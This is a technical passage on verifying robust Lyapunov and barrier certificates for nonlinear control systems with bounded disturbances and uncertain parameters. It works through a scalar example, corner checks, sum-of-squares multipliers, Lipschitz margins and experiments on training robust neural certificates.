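The number b is the ultimate bound. "Uniformly" means that T may depend on s and b but not on the starting moment t₀.

The proof uses two sublevel sets, one inside the other. In the scalar example the outer set is V ≤ 0.3362, which is |x| ≤ 0.82, and the inner set is V ≤ 0.00845, which is |x| ≤ 0.13. The argument runs as follows:

- A trajectory that starts in the outer set cannot leave it, because V is decreasing at its edge.
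- Between the two sets, V falls at a rate of at least 0.00023 per unit of time. It has at most 0.328 to lose, so the trajectory enters the inner set after 1,400 time units at the latest.
- It cannot leave the inner set again, because V is decreasing at that edge too.

The inner set is the residual set, and the ultimate bound is 0.13. Inside the residual set, the trajectory may move in any direction, including away from the origin for a while. The time limit is very pessimistic because it applies the slowest rate of decrease to the whole path. Solving the worst-case equation directly gives about 11.5 time units.

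With several state variables, the residual set may differ from the neighbourhood that the query excludes. Suppose the query excludes a ball of radius μ around the origin, and V = x² + 4y². The smallest sublevel set containing the ball is V ≤ 4μ², which extends to a distance of 2μ along the x axis. A trajectory can therefore enter the ball, leave it and travel as far as 2μ from the origin without violating any condition the solver checked. In the general formula given by Wei and colleagues, α₁ and α₂ are increasing functions with α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|), and the ultimate bound is the distance b at which α₁(b) = α₂(μ). The argument also requires the excluded ball to lie inside the verified sublevel set, which they check separately.

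Their 2026 paper applies this to a pendulum that a motor holds upright. The disturbance is an oscillating torque of up to 0.1 N·m plus a friction torque of 0.1 N·m per radian per second. The verifier confirmed the decrease of V everywhere in a sublevel set except within distance 0.3 of the upright position. With a two-layer network for V, this sublevel set covers about 72 percent of the box of states they considered.

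Ultimate boundedness refers to one fixed disturbance bound. If the actual disturbance turns out to be ten times smaller than w̄, the proved residual set is no smaller. Input-to-state stability is a stronger property that ties the two together. A system is input-to-state stable if every trajectory satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |w|),

where sup |w| is the largest size the disturbance ever takes. The first term represents the effect of the starting state and fades to zero with time. The function γ is increasing with γ(0) = 0, so a smaller disturbance leaves a smaller residual set, and no disturbance leaves none. For a system like the scalar example, which escapes from far-off states, the property can hold only locally, for limited starting states and disturbances.

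A certificate proves input-to-state stability if V decreases whenever |x| ≥ ρ(sup |w|), for some increasing function ρ with ρ(0) = 0. This changes one idea in the query: the excluded neighbourhood now grows and shrinks with w. For the scalar example on |x| ≤ 0.5, the engineer can replace the fixed exclusion by the two assertions

```
(assert (>= (* x x) (* 4 w w)))                ; |x| >= 2|w|
(assert (>= (* x x) 0.0001))                   ; for the solver's sake
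```

Since |w| is then at most |x|/2, V' is at most −0.3x² + x⁴, which is at most −0.05x² in this region. The solver returns "unsat", so this single query covers every disturbance size up to 0.1. Trajectories from |x| ≤ 0.5 settle to where |x| is at most about twice the largest disturbance. The second assertion limits the solver's proof to distances above 0.01, but the hand calculation also covers smaller distances.

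Wei and colleagues (2023) derive input-to-state stability from the margin κ·|x|² in their nominal query. If the model error has size at most d̄ and the gradient of V has length at most L, half of the margin offsets the error wherever |x| ≥ √(2·L·d̄/κ), and the other half remains as decrease in V. Every point on the boundary of the sublevel set must satisfy this inequality, because otherwise a trajectory might leave the region where the bounds on the error and the gradient hold.

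### Disturbances that vanish at the equilibrium

Some disturbances fade as the system approaches its operating point. Friction in a joint vanishes when the joint is at rest, and an actuator that is off by ten percent makes no error when the command is zero. If the scalar example has the bound |w| ≤ 0.1|x| in place of |w| ≤ 0.1, the worst case becomes

V' = −0.8x² + x⁴ + 0.1x² = −x²·(0.7 − x²),

which is negative for 0 < |x| < √0.7 ≈ 0.837. Both parts of V' that matter near the origin are now quadratic, and the decrease is the larger one. The hole closes, and every trajectory that starts in this range converges to the origin.

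It is better to write the new bound in the query as w = 0.1·x·v, with a new variable v between −1 and 1, than as w² ≤ 0.01x². Then V' = x²·(−a + x² + 0.1v). For x ≠ 0 the factor x² does not affect the sign, so the solver only has to check whether x² + 0.1v − a can be zero or more. On |x| ≤ 0.83 this expression is at most −0.011, so the query does not need to exclude a neighbourhood of the origin.

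A vanishing bound is a stronger assumption about the plant, and the engineer needs a physical reason for it. Wind, for example, can still push on a drone that has reached its target. In the pendulum of Wei and colleagues, the friction torque vanishes at rest but the oscillating torque does not. The bound on the combined torque therefore stays at 0.1 N·m in the upright position, so the proof establishes convergence to a residual set.

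### Parameters that move the equilibrium

If w is an unknown constant, such as a steady load, the point where the system comes to rest is also unknown. *Region of attraction analysis of nonlinear stochastic systems using Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2019) collects the resting points for all values of the uncertain parameter into an equilibrium set. It defines the region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the distance to this equilibrium set tends to zero with probability one.

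In the scalar example, every state with |x| ≤ 0.1276 is an equilibrium of some allowed plant. This is exactly the interval around the origin where the robust condition fails, so V = x²/2 gives the smallest residual set possible without more information about a and w.

The proof can say more if V may depend on the parameters. One way is to declare the unknown equilibrium as a variable y, assert the equation −a·y + y³ + w = 0, and use V = (x − y)²/2, half the squared distance to the equilibrium. Subtracting the equation for y from the velocity gives

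V' = −(x − y)²·(a − x² − x·y − y²).

For |x| ≤ 0.8 and |y| ≤ 0.128, the sum x² + x·y + y² is at most 0.76, which is below the smallest a. So V decreases for every x other than y. The first query showed that trajectories cannot leave |x| ≤ 0.8, whatever a and w are, so each plant with constant a and w converges to its own equilibrium from anywhere in that interval.

*Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (2016) also uses a Lyapunov function that depends on the parameters and an invariant set that does not. Earlier methods computed a region of attraction for each parameter value and then had to intersect these regions, a step that a fixed invariant set makes unnecessary.

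The engineer must check separately that every parameter value has an equilibrium within the bounds on y. If a value has none, the query has no solution for it and passes it unchecked. In the scalar example an equilibrium always exists, because the velocity points inwards at both 0.128 and −0.128 and must be zero somewhere between them.

*Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics and SOS Programming* offers a method that never refers to the equilibrium's position. A contraction metric M(x) is a way of measuring distance, possibly different at each state, under which neighbouring trajectories always approach each other. If an equilibrium exists, all trajectories converge to it, wherever it is. The metric also supplies a Lyapunov function,

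V(x, p) = f(x, p)ᵀ·M(x)·f(x, p),

which is zero exactly where the velocity is zero and so moves with the equilibrium. In the scalar example M can be 1. Then V = f² and V' = −2f²·(a − 3x²), which is negative for |x| < 0.516 except at the equilibrium itself.

The paper tests the idea on a model of a jet engine with an unknown constant added to one equation. An earlier method based on a fixed Lyapunov function proved stability for constants up to 0.0051 in size. A contraction metric of degree six proved it for constants up to 1.023, about 200 times as large. The equilibrium becomes unstable above roughly 1.023, so stability cannot be proved over a wider symmetric range.

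These methods require constant parameters. If w varies with no known limit on its rate, the engineer has to return to a residual set.

### Barrier conditions

A barrier has three conditions, and only the one on B' contains the dynamics, so the queries for the initial and unsafe sets do not change. For the robust version, the third query must check that B' < 0 for every state with B(x) = 0 and every allowed p.

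To show that the scalar example never leaves |x| ≤ 0.5, take B = x² − 0.25. The boundary consists of the two points 0.5 and −0.5. The greatest outward velocity there is

0.125 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.175,

so even the worst plant moves inwards. Since B' is 2x times the velocity, and 2x = 1 at x = 0.5, its largest value is also −0.175. In the query, the equation x² = 0.25 replaces the region and the excluded neighbourhood. The hole around the origin does not matter, because safety does not require the state to settle.

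*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* points out that if the boundary is closed and bounded, a barrier that satisfies the strict condition for the nominal dynamics also satisfies it under sufficiently small disturbances. The nominal check does not determine how small is sufficient, but the robust query determines whether the stated w̄ is small enough.

Prajna and Jadbabaie's version weakens the inequality to B' ≤ 0 but requires it at every state, which is much harder to satisfy in the scalar example. At x = 0.05, with a = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the barrier above has B' = +0.006, so it fails although it describes a safe set. At each state in the hole, some allowed plants move left and others move right, so B' ≤ 0 forces the gradient of B to be zero there, and B must be constant on the interval |x| ≤ 0.1276. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere and cannot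 separate safe states from unsafe ones. A search over polynomials, the main attraction of this version, therefore finds no barrier for this system.

The condition that Li and colleagues use also applies throughout the safe set, but it allows some movement towards the boundary. With h = 0.25 − x², it requires h' ≥ −α·h for every state in the set and every a and w. In the hole, h' is never below about −0.006 and h is above 0.23, so α = 1 satisfies the condition there by a wide margin. Outside the hole, h' is positive. The query contains no equation, which suits a verifier that works with boxes, but the verifier has to cover the whole set instead of just its boundary.

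A proof of robust decrease also establishes barriers without a further check. V decreases for 0.13 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.82, so B = V − c satisfies the strict condition for every level c between 0.00845 and 0.3362. The reverse does not hold, because a barrier query covers only one boundary and does not establish decrease at states further in.

### Discrete time

Many controllers act in steps, and engineers often model the controlled plant in the same way, by a rule x⁺ = f(x, w) that gives the next state from the current one. There is no derivative, so the robust condition compares two values of V:

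V(f(x, w)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in the region and every allowed w.

The uncertain quantity is now inside V, which can change the worst-case values. Suppose the scalar example moves in steps of length h, with x⁺ = x + h·(−a·x + x³ + w). For h = 0.1 it behaves much as before. For h = 2, take x = 0.2, a = 1.2 and w = −0.1. The next state is 0.2 − 0.664 = −0.464, and V rises from 0.02 to 0.108. The failure occurs because the strongest pull towards the origin, a = 1.2, makes the state overshoot. In continuous time the dangerous value was a = 0.8. An engineer who carried that value over as the worst case would miss this, but a query with a as a variable finds it.

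Jumps also affect the residual set. A continuous-time trajectory must cross the edge of a set to leave it, so decrease at the edge is enough to keep it inside, but a discrete-time trajectory can jump from the inside straight to the outside. With h = 2, the state x = 0.1 can go to −0.338 in a single step. The check therefore needs an additional query to determine whether any state in the residual set has a possible next state outside it. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) build this requirement into their definitions by replacing the equilibrium with a robust invariant set, from which no allowed disturbance leads out. V is zero on this set and positive elsewhere. At every state in the domain of attraction outside this set, V(x) must exceed the supremum of V(f(x, w)) over all allowed w.

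In discrete time, checking a barrier certificate only on the boundary is not enough, because a trajectory can jump over it. The definition in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* requires that from every state on the safe side of the barrier, every possible next state is also on the safe side. The inequality expressing this condition need not be strict, because the condition directly states that the safe set is invariant.

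When the source of the error is unknown, the natural uncertainty model is a ball around the predicted next state. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, use this form for controllers that must reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. Their certificate V is at most β on the initial states, at least some larger number on the unsafe states, and never below a constant c. The robust condition is

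V(x) − V(y) ≥ m for every y within distance d̄ of f(x),

where f(x) is the predicted next state and m > 0 is a fixed amount. It applies to every x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β. In the query, y is simply one more vector of variables, with the ball as its bound, and the solver looks for a pair (x, y) with V(x) − V(y) < m.

V starts at β or below and decreases by at least m at each step, so it never reaches the level of the unsafe states. Since V also cannot drop below c, the system must reach the goal within about (β − c)/m steps. The goal region serves as the residual set, since V is not required to decrease inside it.

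Wang and colleagues measured the largest d̄ that a neural network verifier could confirm for each certificate. They bounded each component of the error separately, so their error balls are boxes. For a pendulum, a certificate from ordinary training tolerated errors of up to 0.0015 per step, and the best of their robust training methods raised this to 0.0084. For a docking task with four state variables, the tolerated error rose from 0.0094 to 0.0172. These are errors in the state after one step, not in the velocity. A disturbance that adds up to w̄ to the velocity moves the state by roughly w̄·h in a short step of length h, so the same plant needs a different error bound in each form of the condition.

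## Eliminating uncertain variables before the solver runs

Each uncertain quantity in the query adds a dimension for the solver to search. Often a short calculation can find the worst value at each state, or at least bound the worst-case effect, before the solver runs. The solver then searches only over the state x. An elimination is exact if the new condition is equivalent to the robust condition. It is conservative if the new condition implies the robust one but some valid certificates fail it.

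### Checking only the corners

Suppose the vector field is affine in the parameters, so that

f(x, p) = f₀(x) + p₁·f₁(x) + … + p_k·f_k(x),

and P is a polytope with corners v₁, …, v_N. For a fixed x, V' is then affine in p too. Every p in P is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights λ₁, …, λ_N that add up to 1, and an affine function of an average is the average of its values:

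V'(x, p) = λ₁·V'(x, v₁) + … + λ_N·V'(x, v_N).

If V' is negative at every corner, the right side is negative, so V' is negative for every p in P. The converse holds because the corners belong to P, so the elimination is exact. *Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2024) uses this argument to replace infinitely many possible linear systems with the finitely many at the corners.

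In the scalar example, V' is affine in a and w, and the uncertainty model is a rectangle, so four queries in x alone, one for each corner, replace the query in x, a and w. The worst corner is a = 0.8, w = 0.1 for positive x and a = 0.8, w = −0.1 for negative x. Because the worst corner can change with the state, an engineer cannot in general check only one "worst plant".

Like any robust check with a single V, the corner check also covers parameters that vary with time. *Construction of Lyapunov density for nonautonomous dynamical systems on hypertorus* (2026) uses it for oscillators with a time-varying disturbance. Its certificate is a density function, which proves convergence from almost every starting state, and the same density must pass the check at every corner.

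All the corners have to share one certificate. If the parameter is really constant, this can be very conservative, as the earlier example of a jumping parameter showed. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (2026) gives a discrete-time example with the matrix

A(η) = [0.4, 1 − η; η, 0.4],

where the semicolon separates the rows and the next state is A(η)·x. The system is stable for every constant η between 0 and 1, but not if η may alternate between 0 and 1. The paper's remedy is to cut the parameter set into cells and give each cell its own certificate. This suits a constant parameter, which stays in one cell.

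Using a separate V at each corner, instead of one V for all of them, does not prove stability for the values in between. If 0.6 replaces 0.4 in the matrix, the systems at η = 0 and η = 1 are still stable, but the system at η = 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 1.1 and is unstable.

A box with k uncertain parameters has 2^k corners, which can be too many to check separately. Ten parameters give 1,024 corners, and twenty give over a million. A single query can replace these checks because each parameter in a box can take its worst value independently of the others. Let c_j(x) = ∇V(x)·f_j(x) be the coefficient of p_j in V'. The worst p_j is the upper end of its interval where c_j is positive and the lower end where c_j is negative. If the interval has midpoint q_j and half-width h_j, the largest contribution of p_j to V' is q_j·c_j + h_j·|c_j|. The single query therefore contains k absolute values, one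 for each parameter.

The same calculation works for control inputs, where the engineer wants the best value instead of the worst. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) ask whether every safe state has some input that satisfies the barrier condition. A plain solver cannot take such a question directly. However, the input enters linearly and each component has its own range, so the best value of each component lies at one end of its range. They can therefore replace "there exists" with a maximum over the two ends of each range.

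### When the corners are not enough

If a parameter enters nonlinearly, the worst value may lie in the interior. Consider

dx/dt = −0.5x + x·sin p, with p between 0 and π.

For V = x²/2, the derivative is V' = x²·(sin p − 0.5). At both ends of the interval, sin p is zero and V' = −0.5x², so the corner check passes. But at p = π/2, V' = +0.5x² and the system is unstable.

The pendulum with uncertain length and mass has the same difficulty, so checking its four extreme cases was not enough. But its equation is affine in the two coefficients g/l and 1/(m·l²), and the polygon given earlier contains every possible pair of them. Four queries, one at each corner of the polygon with numbers in place of the coefficients, are therefore enough to check every pendulum. The check is exact for the polygon but slightly conservative for the pendulums, because the polygon also contains pairs that none of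 them can have.

Checking the corners is also enough when V' is convex in p but not affine, because a convex function's value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values at those points. On a box, V' can also contain products of different parameters, because it is still affine in each parameter while the others stay fixed. We can therefore move the parameters to ends of their intervals one at a time without lowering V'.

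In discrete time, the uncertain quantity appears inside V. If the next state is affine in the uncertain quantities and V is quadratic and convex, then V(f(x, w)) is convex in w and checking the corners is enough. This covers the earlier example with step length h = 2, where the dangerous corner had a = 1.2. A neural network V is usually not convex, so its largest value may be inside the set of possible next states rather than at a corner. Where the structure does not allow a corner check, Wei and colleagues recommend branch-and-bound over the state and the parameters together.

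### The worst disturbance in closed form

A ball of disturbances has no corners, but its worst member has a simple formula. Let the disturbance d add G·d to the velocity, where the matrix G gives the effect of each component of d on each state variable, and let ‖d‖₂ ≤ w̄, with ‖·‖₂ the Euclidean length. The disturbance contributes

∇V·(G·d) = (Gᵀ∇V)·d

to V', where Gᵀ is the transpose of G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the contribution is at most ‖Gᵀ∇V‖₂·w̄. The disturbance of length w̄ that points in the direction of Gᵀ∇V reaches this value. If Gᵀ∇V is zero, every disturbance contributes zero. The robust condition is therefore exactly

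∇V·f₀ + ‖Gᵀ∇V‖₂·w̄ < 0,

and d has disappeared, however many components it had. The bound w̄ may depend on x, as it does in the condition that Wei and colleagues use for both training and verification.

In the scalar example, G is 1 and ∇V is x, so the disturbance contributes 0.1·|x|. With the corner a = 0.8, the condition becomes −0.8x² + x⁴ + 0.1·|x| < 0, which matches the earlier hand calculation.

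The matrix G keeps the term no larger than it has to be. In the pendulum that Wei and colleagues study, the disturbance torque adds at most (0.1 + 0.1·|y|)·|∂V/∂y| to V', where y is the angular velocity. Using the length of the whole gradient in place of |∂V/∂y| would make the condition unnecessarily strict.

If the disturbance is bounded in a different norm, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean length. The dual norm of a vector z is the largest value of z·d over all d of norm at most 1. If each component of d has size at most w̄, the worst disturbance contributes w̄ times the sum of the absolute values of the components of Gᵀ∇V, which is the same result the endpoint rule for boxes gives. Enclosing this box in a Euclidean ball of radius √n·w̄, where n is the number of components of d, would also be sound, but conservative.

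A disadvantage of the formula is that a norm is not smooth at zero. For example, the graph of 0.1·|x| has a kink at x = 0. The same happens wherever Gᵀ∇V is zero, including at the equilibrium, where V has its minimum. Wei and colleagues tighten their branch-and-bound with Taylor expansions, which require derivatives, so they cannot expand the whole condition directly. They expand ∇V, which is smooth, and use the expansion to bound the absolute value of each component of Gᵀ∇V over a box of states. The norm of these bounds is an upper bound on the norm of Gᵀ∇V. It is slightly too large on a big box but becomes accurate as the boxes shrink.

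For a solver that accepts only polynomials, the engineer can square the norm away. The robust condition fails exactly when

∇V·f₀ ≥ 0 or (∇V·f₀)² ≤ w̄²·‖Gᵀ∇V‖₂².

Both parts are polynomial if V, f₀ and G are, and the query is still exact. The cost is that squaring doubles the degree.

### Sum-of-squares multipliers

For polynomial systems there is also a way to prove the condition by algebra, without searching over states at all. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative. Describe the region and the uncertainty model by polynomial inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, …, g_k ≥ 0, and look for an identity

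−V' = s₀ + s₁·g₁ + … + s_k·g_k,

in which every s is a sum of squares. Wherever all the g's are non-negative, so is the right side, and V cannot increase there. This is the S-procedure, and s₁, …, s_k are its multipliers.

For the scalar example with a = 0.8, one such identity is

0.8x² − x⁴ − x·w = (0.01 − w²) + (x² − 0.02)·(0.5 − x²) + (w − x/2)² + 0.03x².

Multiplying out the right side confirms the identity. The left side is −V'. On the right, 0.01 − w² is non-negative because |w| ≤ 0.1, and the product is non-negative for x² between 0.02 and 0.5. The remaining terms are squares. So V' ≤ −0.03x² for every allowed w and every |x| between about 0.142 and 0.707. A larger a adds the non-negative term (a − 0.8)·x² to the left side, so the proof covers the whole interval for a.

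The exact range of decrease is |x| from 0.128 to 0.823, but the identity proves decrease on only part of it because it replaces the disturbance's worst contribution, 0.1·|x|, with the smooth upper bound 0.01 + x²/4. This bound equals 0.1·|x| at |x| = 0.2 and is larger everywhere else. Even with the best choice of the other terms, it would prove decrease only for |x| between about 0.137 and 0.729. Higher-degree multipliers can follow the kink in 0.1·|x| at x = 0 more closely and recover more of the range.

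Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can find the multipliers and search for the coefficients of V at the same time, whereas the other eliminations in this section start from a given V. Fochesato and colleagues use the S-procedure in their designs for bounded disturbances. To make the problem convex, they require their barrier inequality to hold at every state, not just at those in the safe set, which they note is conservative.

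Failing to find an identity does not refute the certificate, because one of higher degree may exist. Putinar's theorem guarantees an identity of some degree if −V' is strictly positive on the set and the inequalities satisfy a technical condition that also makes the set bounded. The theorem does not specify the degree, and the identity's multipliers may depend on both x and the uncertain quantities.

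Jie Wang (2026), in *Restricted-Multiplier Positivstellensätze for Polynomial Optimization with Affine Parameters*, proves that the multipliers can depend on x alone if −V' and the inequalities are affine in the parameters. The theorem again requires strict positivity and a boundedness condition. The scalar example shows how this works. Write |w| ≤ 0.1 as the two inequalities 0.1 − w ≥ 0 and 0.1 + w ≥ 0, and give them the multipliers (x + 0.2)²/0.8 and (x − 0.2)²/0.8. Their weighted sum is

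0.01 + x²/4 − x·w,

which replaces the two terms with w² in the identity above. The disturbance now appears only to the first power, and the proof covers the same states.

The theorem guarantees an identity of some degree, but at a fixed degree the restriction can reduce accuracy. In Jie Wang's tests on random polynomials, the restricted and unrestricted methods gave practically the same bound in 38 of 42 cases. In the other four, the restricted bound was weaker by 0.011 to 0.109.

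Multipliers that depend only on x can also be too restrictive when a condition requires a matrix to be positive definite, as is common for linear systems. With two or more parameters, the matrix can be positive definite for all allowed values even though no certificate with such multipliers exists. In Jie Wang's example, two parameters between −1 and 1 multiply fixed matrices, and these terms are scaled by the same constant c. The matrix remains positive definite for c up to about 0.707, but a certificate with multipliers in x alone exists only for c up to 0.5.

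### Paying for the disturbance with a margin

The crudest elimination uses only the Lipschitz constant L of V. If V is differentiable, its gradient has norm at most L everywhere, so a disturbance of size w̄ added directly to the velocity can raise V' by at most L·w̄. It is therefore enough to check that the nominal V' is always below −L·w̄, a condition with no uncertain variables or norms. The earlier use of the margin κ·|x|² to absorb a model error is an example of this approach, which also works for learned models once an error bound is available.

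The price is that the steepest slope of V counts everywhere. For V = x²/2 on |x| ≤ 0.82, the Lipschitz constant is 0.82, so the condition becomes

0.8x² − x⁴ > 0.082.

On this region it holds only for |x| above about 0.348, so the residual set is more than two and a half times as wide as the exact condition allows. The loss depends on how much the slope of V varies. If V = |x|, the slope has size 1 at every state except the origin, so L·w̄ = 0.1 is exactly the disturbance's worst contribution and the margin loses nothing, although the two functions have the same sublevel sets.

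*Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (2022) contains an earlier theorem of this type for piecewise linear Lyapunov functions V. Such a V remains valid under any perturbation smaller than its decrease margin divided by its largest slope.

The margin is more useful in discrete time, where the disturbance is inside V and the dual-norm formula is no longer exact. Suppose V(x) − V(f(x)) ≥ m₀ at every relevant state, and let y be any state within distance d̄ of the predicted next state f(x). Then V(y) is at most V(f(x)) + L·d̄, and therefore

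V(x) − V(y) ≥ m₀ − L·d̄.

Wang and colleagues prove this for the goal-reaching certificates described earlier. The robust condition holds if d̄ is less than m₀/L. A designer can tolerate larger errors by making V fall faster or by making it less steep. Scaling V up does not help, because it multiplies m₀ and L by the same factor.

### Training certificates for robustness

Wang and colleagues compared ways of building this robustness into neural certificates for their pendulum and docking tasks. The controller and certificate were both ReLU networks, and the certificate had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. They first trained the controller by reinforcement learning. They then trained it together with the certificate in a loop, using the network verifier Marabou to check the result and adding new samples around each counterexample. Marabou handles piecewise-linear functions, so they enclosed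 the sine in the pendulum's dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds.

The baseline training penalised samples where V fell by less than m₀ in one nominal step, with m₀ = 0.005 for the pendulum and 0.01 for docking. They chose these values as the largest that the baseline could learn. Three other methods aimed at robustness:

- Adversarial training searches by gradient steps for the next state near f(x) with the highest V, and penalises the sample if V does not fall enough even there. The search can miss the true worst case.
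- The neighbourhood method requires V to fall by m₀ + L·d̄ at each sample, with an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in place of L. This covers every perturbation at the samples, but leaves the states between them to the verifier.
- The Lipschitz-limit method keeps the nominal decrease condition and penalises the network if its Lipschitz bound exceeds a chosen limit. The best limits were 3 for the pendulum and 1 for docking.

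The Lipschitz bound is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

After training, Marabou checked the robust condition directly, without the Lipschitz theorem, and a binary search found the largest bound d̄ that passed, to within 0.0001. The table gives these robustness bounds from the main experiment and their means over five repeated trials.

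| Training | Pendulum, main | Pendulum, mean of five | Docking, main | Docking, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Lipschitz limit | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

In the main experiment, the Lipschitz limit raised the pendulum's certified bound by a factor of 5.6, but the repeated trials suggest that the baseline was unusually weak in that run. In those trials, robust training at best about doubled the bound on average, and adversarial training did slightly better than the Lipschitz limit. For docking, the main experiment agrees well with the repeated trials.

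They also attacked the controllers in simulation, choosing at each step the perturbation that gave the largest V they could find. A run succeeded if it reached the goal within 200 steps without entering the unsafe region. Each percentage below is the average for two models, tested from 10,000 random starting states.

| Training | Pendulum 0.005 | Pendulum 0.008 | Pendulum 0.01 | Docking 0.01 | Docking 0.03 | Docking 0.05 |
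|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72% | 41% | 39% | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 51% | 17% |
| Neighbourhood | 78% | 68% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Lipschitz limit | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Random perturbations of up to 0.05 caused no failures for any method in either task, so testing the pendulum only with random noise would have shown no difference between the baseline and the robust controllers. The attacks are a harder test, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a controller is safe. The docking controllers with a Lipschitz limit survived every attack at 0.03 but were certified only up to 0.0172. Between these two values, the controllers may be safe, or a stronger attack may make them fail.

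Wang and colleagues study only perturbations of the state, leaving errors in the dynamics, the observations and the controller's output to future work. They also note that adversarial training generalises poorly beyond the perturbations used in training, as the docking results show. A tighter Lipschitz limit makes training harder. With a limit of 0.8, docking training did not converge within 12 hours.

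### How much the Lipschitz bound gives away

The published settings allow a comparison that Wang and colleagues do not make themselves. For the pendulum, m₀ is 0.005 and the Lipschitz limit is 3, measured with Euclidean distance. Their certified bounds limit each component separately, and an error of d̄ in both of the pendulum's state variables has Euclidean length √2·d̄. The theorem therefore guarantees robustness only for d̄ below

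0.005/(3·√2) ≈ 0.0012.

The direct check proved 0.0084, about seven times as much. For docking, which has four state variables, the same calculation gives 0.01/(1·√4) = 0.005, while the direct check proved 0.0172.

The theorem's bound is conservative for several reasons. The product of spectral norms can exceed the network's steepest slope, and the theorem uses that product as the slope at every state and in the worst direction. It also uses the minimum decrease m₀ even where V decreases much more. The direct check avoids these problems by keeping the next state as a vector of variables. So a low Lipschitz constant can be a good training target even when the constant is a poor way to compute the final bound.

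### Certificates with overwritten values

A further problem with applying the theorem to these certificates is that Wang and colleagues overwrite the network's output with −10 on the goal set and 1.2 on the unsafe set. They took this technique, called filtering, from *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). Filtering makes the condition on the unsafe set true by construction and makes training much easier. In that paper's docking experiments, the unfiltered method produced a verified certificate in only one of 25 trials, while the filtered method succeeded for considerably larger starting regions.

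But the overwritten V generally jumps at the edges of the two sets, and a discontinuous function has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem's premise fails. The underlying network has a Lipschitz constant, but it may not satisfy the decrease condition on its own, because the decrease into the goal may come entirely from the value −10.

A system with one state variable shows that this can matter. Let the goal be 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 and the unsafe set x ≥ 0.6, and suppose the controller moves every state outside the goal to 0.199 in one step. Let the network's output be 0.5 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant L is zero. With the overwritten values, V falls from 0.5 to −10 in one nominal step, and all the nominal conditions hold. With L = 0, the theorem would then permit perturbations of any size. But a perturbation of 0.002 at each step puts the state at 0.201 every time, so it never reaches the goal.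 A perturbation of 0.41 puts it in the unsafe set.

The theorem applies without change if the network itself, before any overwriting, passes all the nominal conditions. Otherwise the engineer can adapt the check that Mandal and colleagues use for filtered certificates. They require that the next state is not unsafe, and that it either lies in the goal or lowers the network's output by the required amount. To allow for perturbations up to d̄, the predicted next state f(x) must satisfy two stronger requirements:

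- f(x) is more than d̄ away from the unsafe set;
- either every state within d̄ of f(x) belongs to the goal, or the network's output falls by at least m + L·d̄, where m > 0 and L is the network's own Lipschitz constant.

Every perturbed next state is then safe, and it either lies in the goal or has a network output at least m lower than before. The jumps no longer matter, because the Lipschitz constant is applied only to the network. The theorem supports the figures of 0.0012 and 0.005 only if the certificates pass one of these stronger checks. The certified bounds in the table do not depend on this repair, since Marabou checked the perturbed next states directly.

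## Obtaining an error bound for an approximate or learned model

The methods described so far assume that the bounds on the uncertain quantities are known. A data sheet may supply the bounds for a mass or a torque. The model-error bound ε is harder to obtain because it must bound the difference between the model and the true dynamics at every state in a region, including states that nobody has measured.

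If the engineer knows the true equations and replaces them with a simpler model to help the solver, a program can compare the two functions and prove a bound ε on the error. If the engineer knows the plant only through measurements, there is no second function to compare with the model, so any bound depends on an assumption about how the plant behaves between the measured states. The two cases are easy to confuse because both produce a single number ε.

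### Enclosing known equations between straight lines

Verifiers for ReLU networks accept only piecewise linear functions, so they cannot take a sine or a cube directly. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) encloses each nonlinear function between two piecewise linear ones.

They first break the equations into small steps. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃.

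After a shift that makes both factors positive, a product x·y becomes exp(log x + log y), so every remaining nonlinear function has only one variable. Each of these functions is then replaced by an upper and a lower bound. Where the function is convex, a chord between two points on its graph gives the upper bound and a tangent gives the lower bound, and where it is concave, the roles are reversed.

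The algorithm chooses the breakpoints that minimise the area between the bound and the function. For chords, this means the function's slope at each breakpoint equals the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints. Solving these equations inexactly loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, because every chord is a valid bound. Shifting all the bounds slightly outward accounts for rounding errors.

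For the term x³ in the scalar example, with x between 0 and 0.9 and three chords, the rule puts the breakpoints at about 0.38 and 0.66, and the chords lie above x³ by at most 0.034. In the worst case, a = 0.8 and w = 0.1, replacing x³ with the chords proves decrease for 0.153 < |x| < 0.795, whereas the exact range is about 0.128 < |x| < 0.823. At x = 0.81 the check reports a violation, although V actually decreases there. More chords would remove this spurious counterexample.

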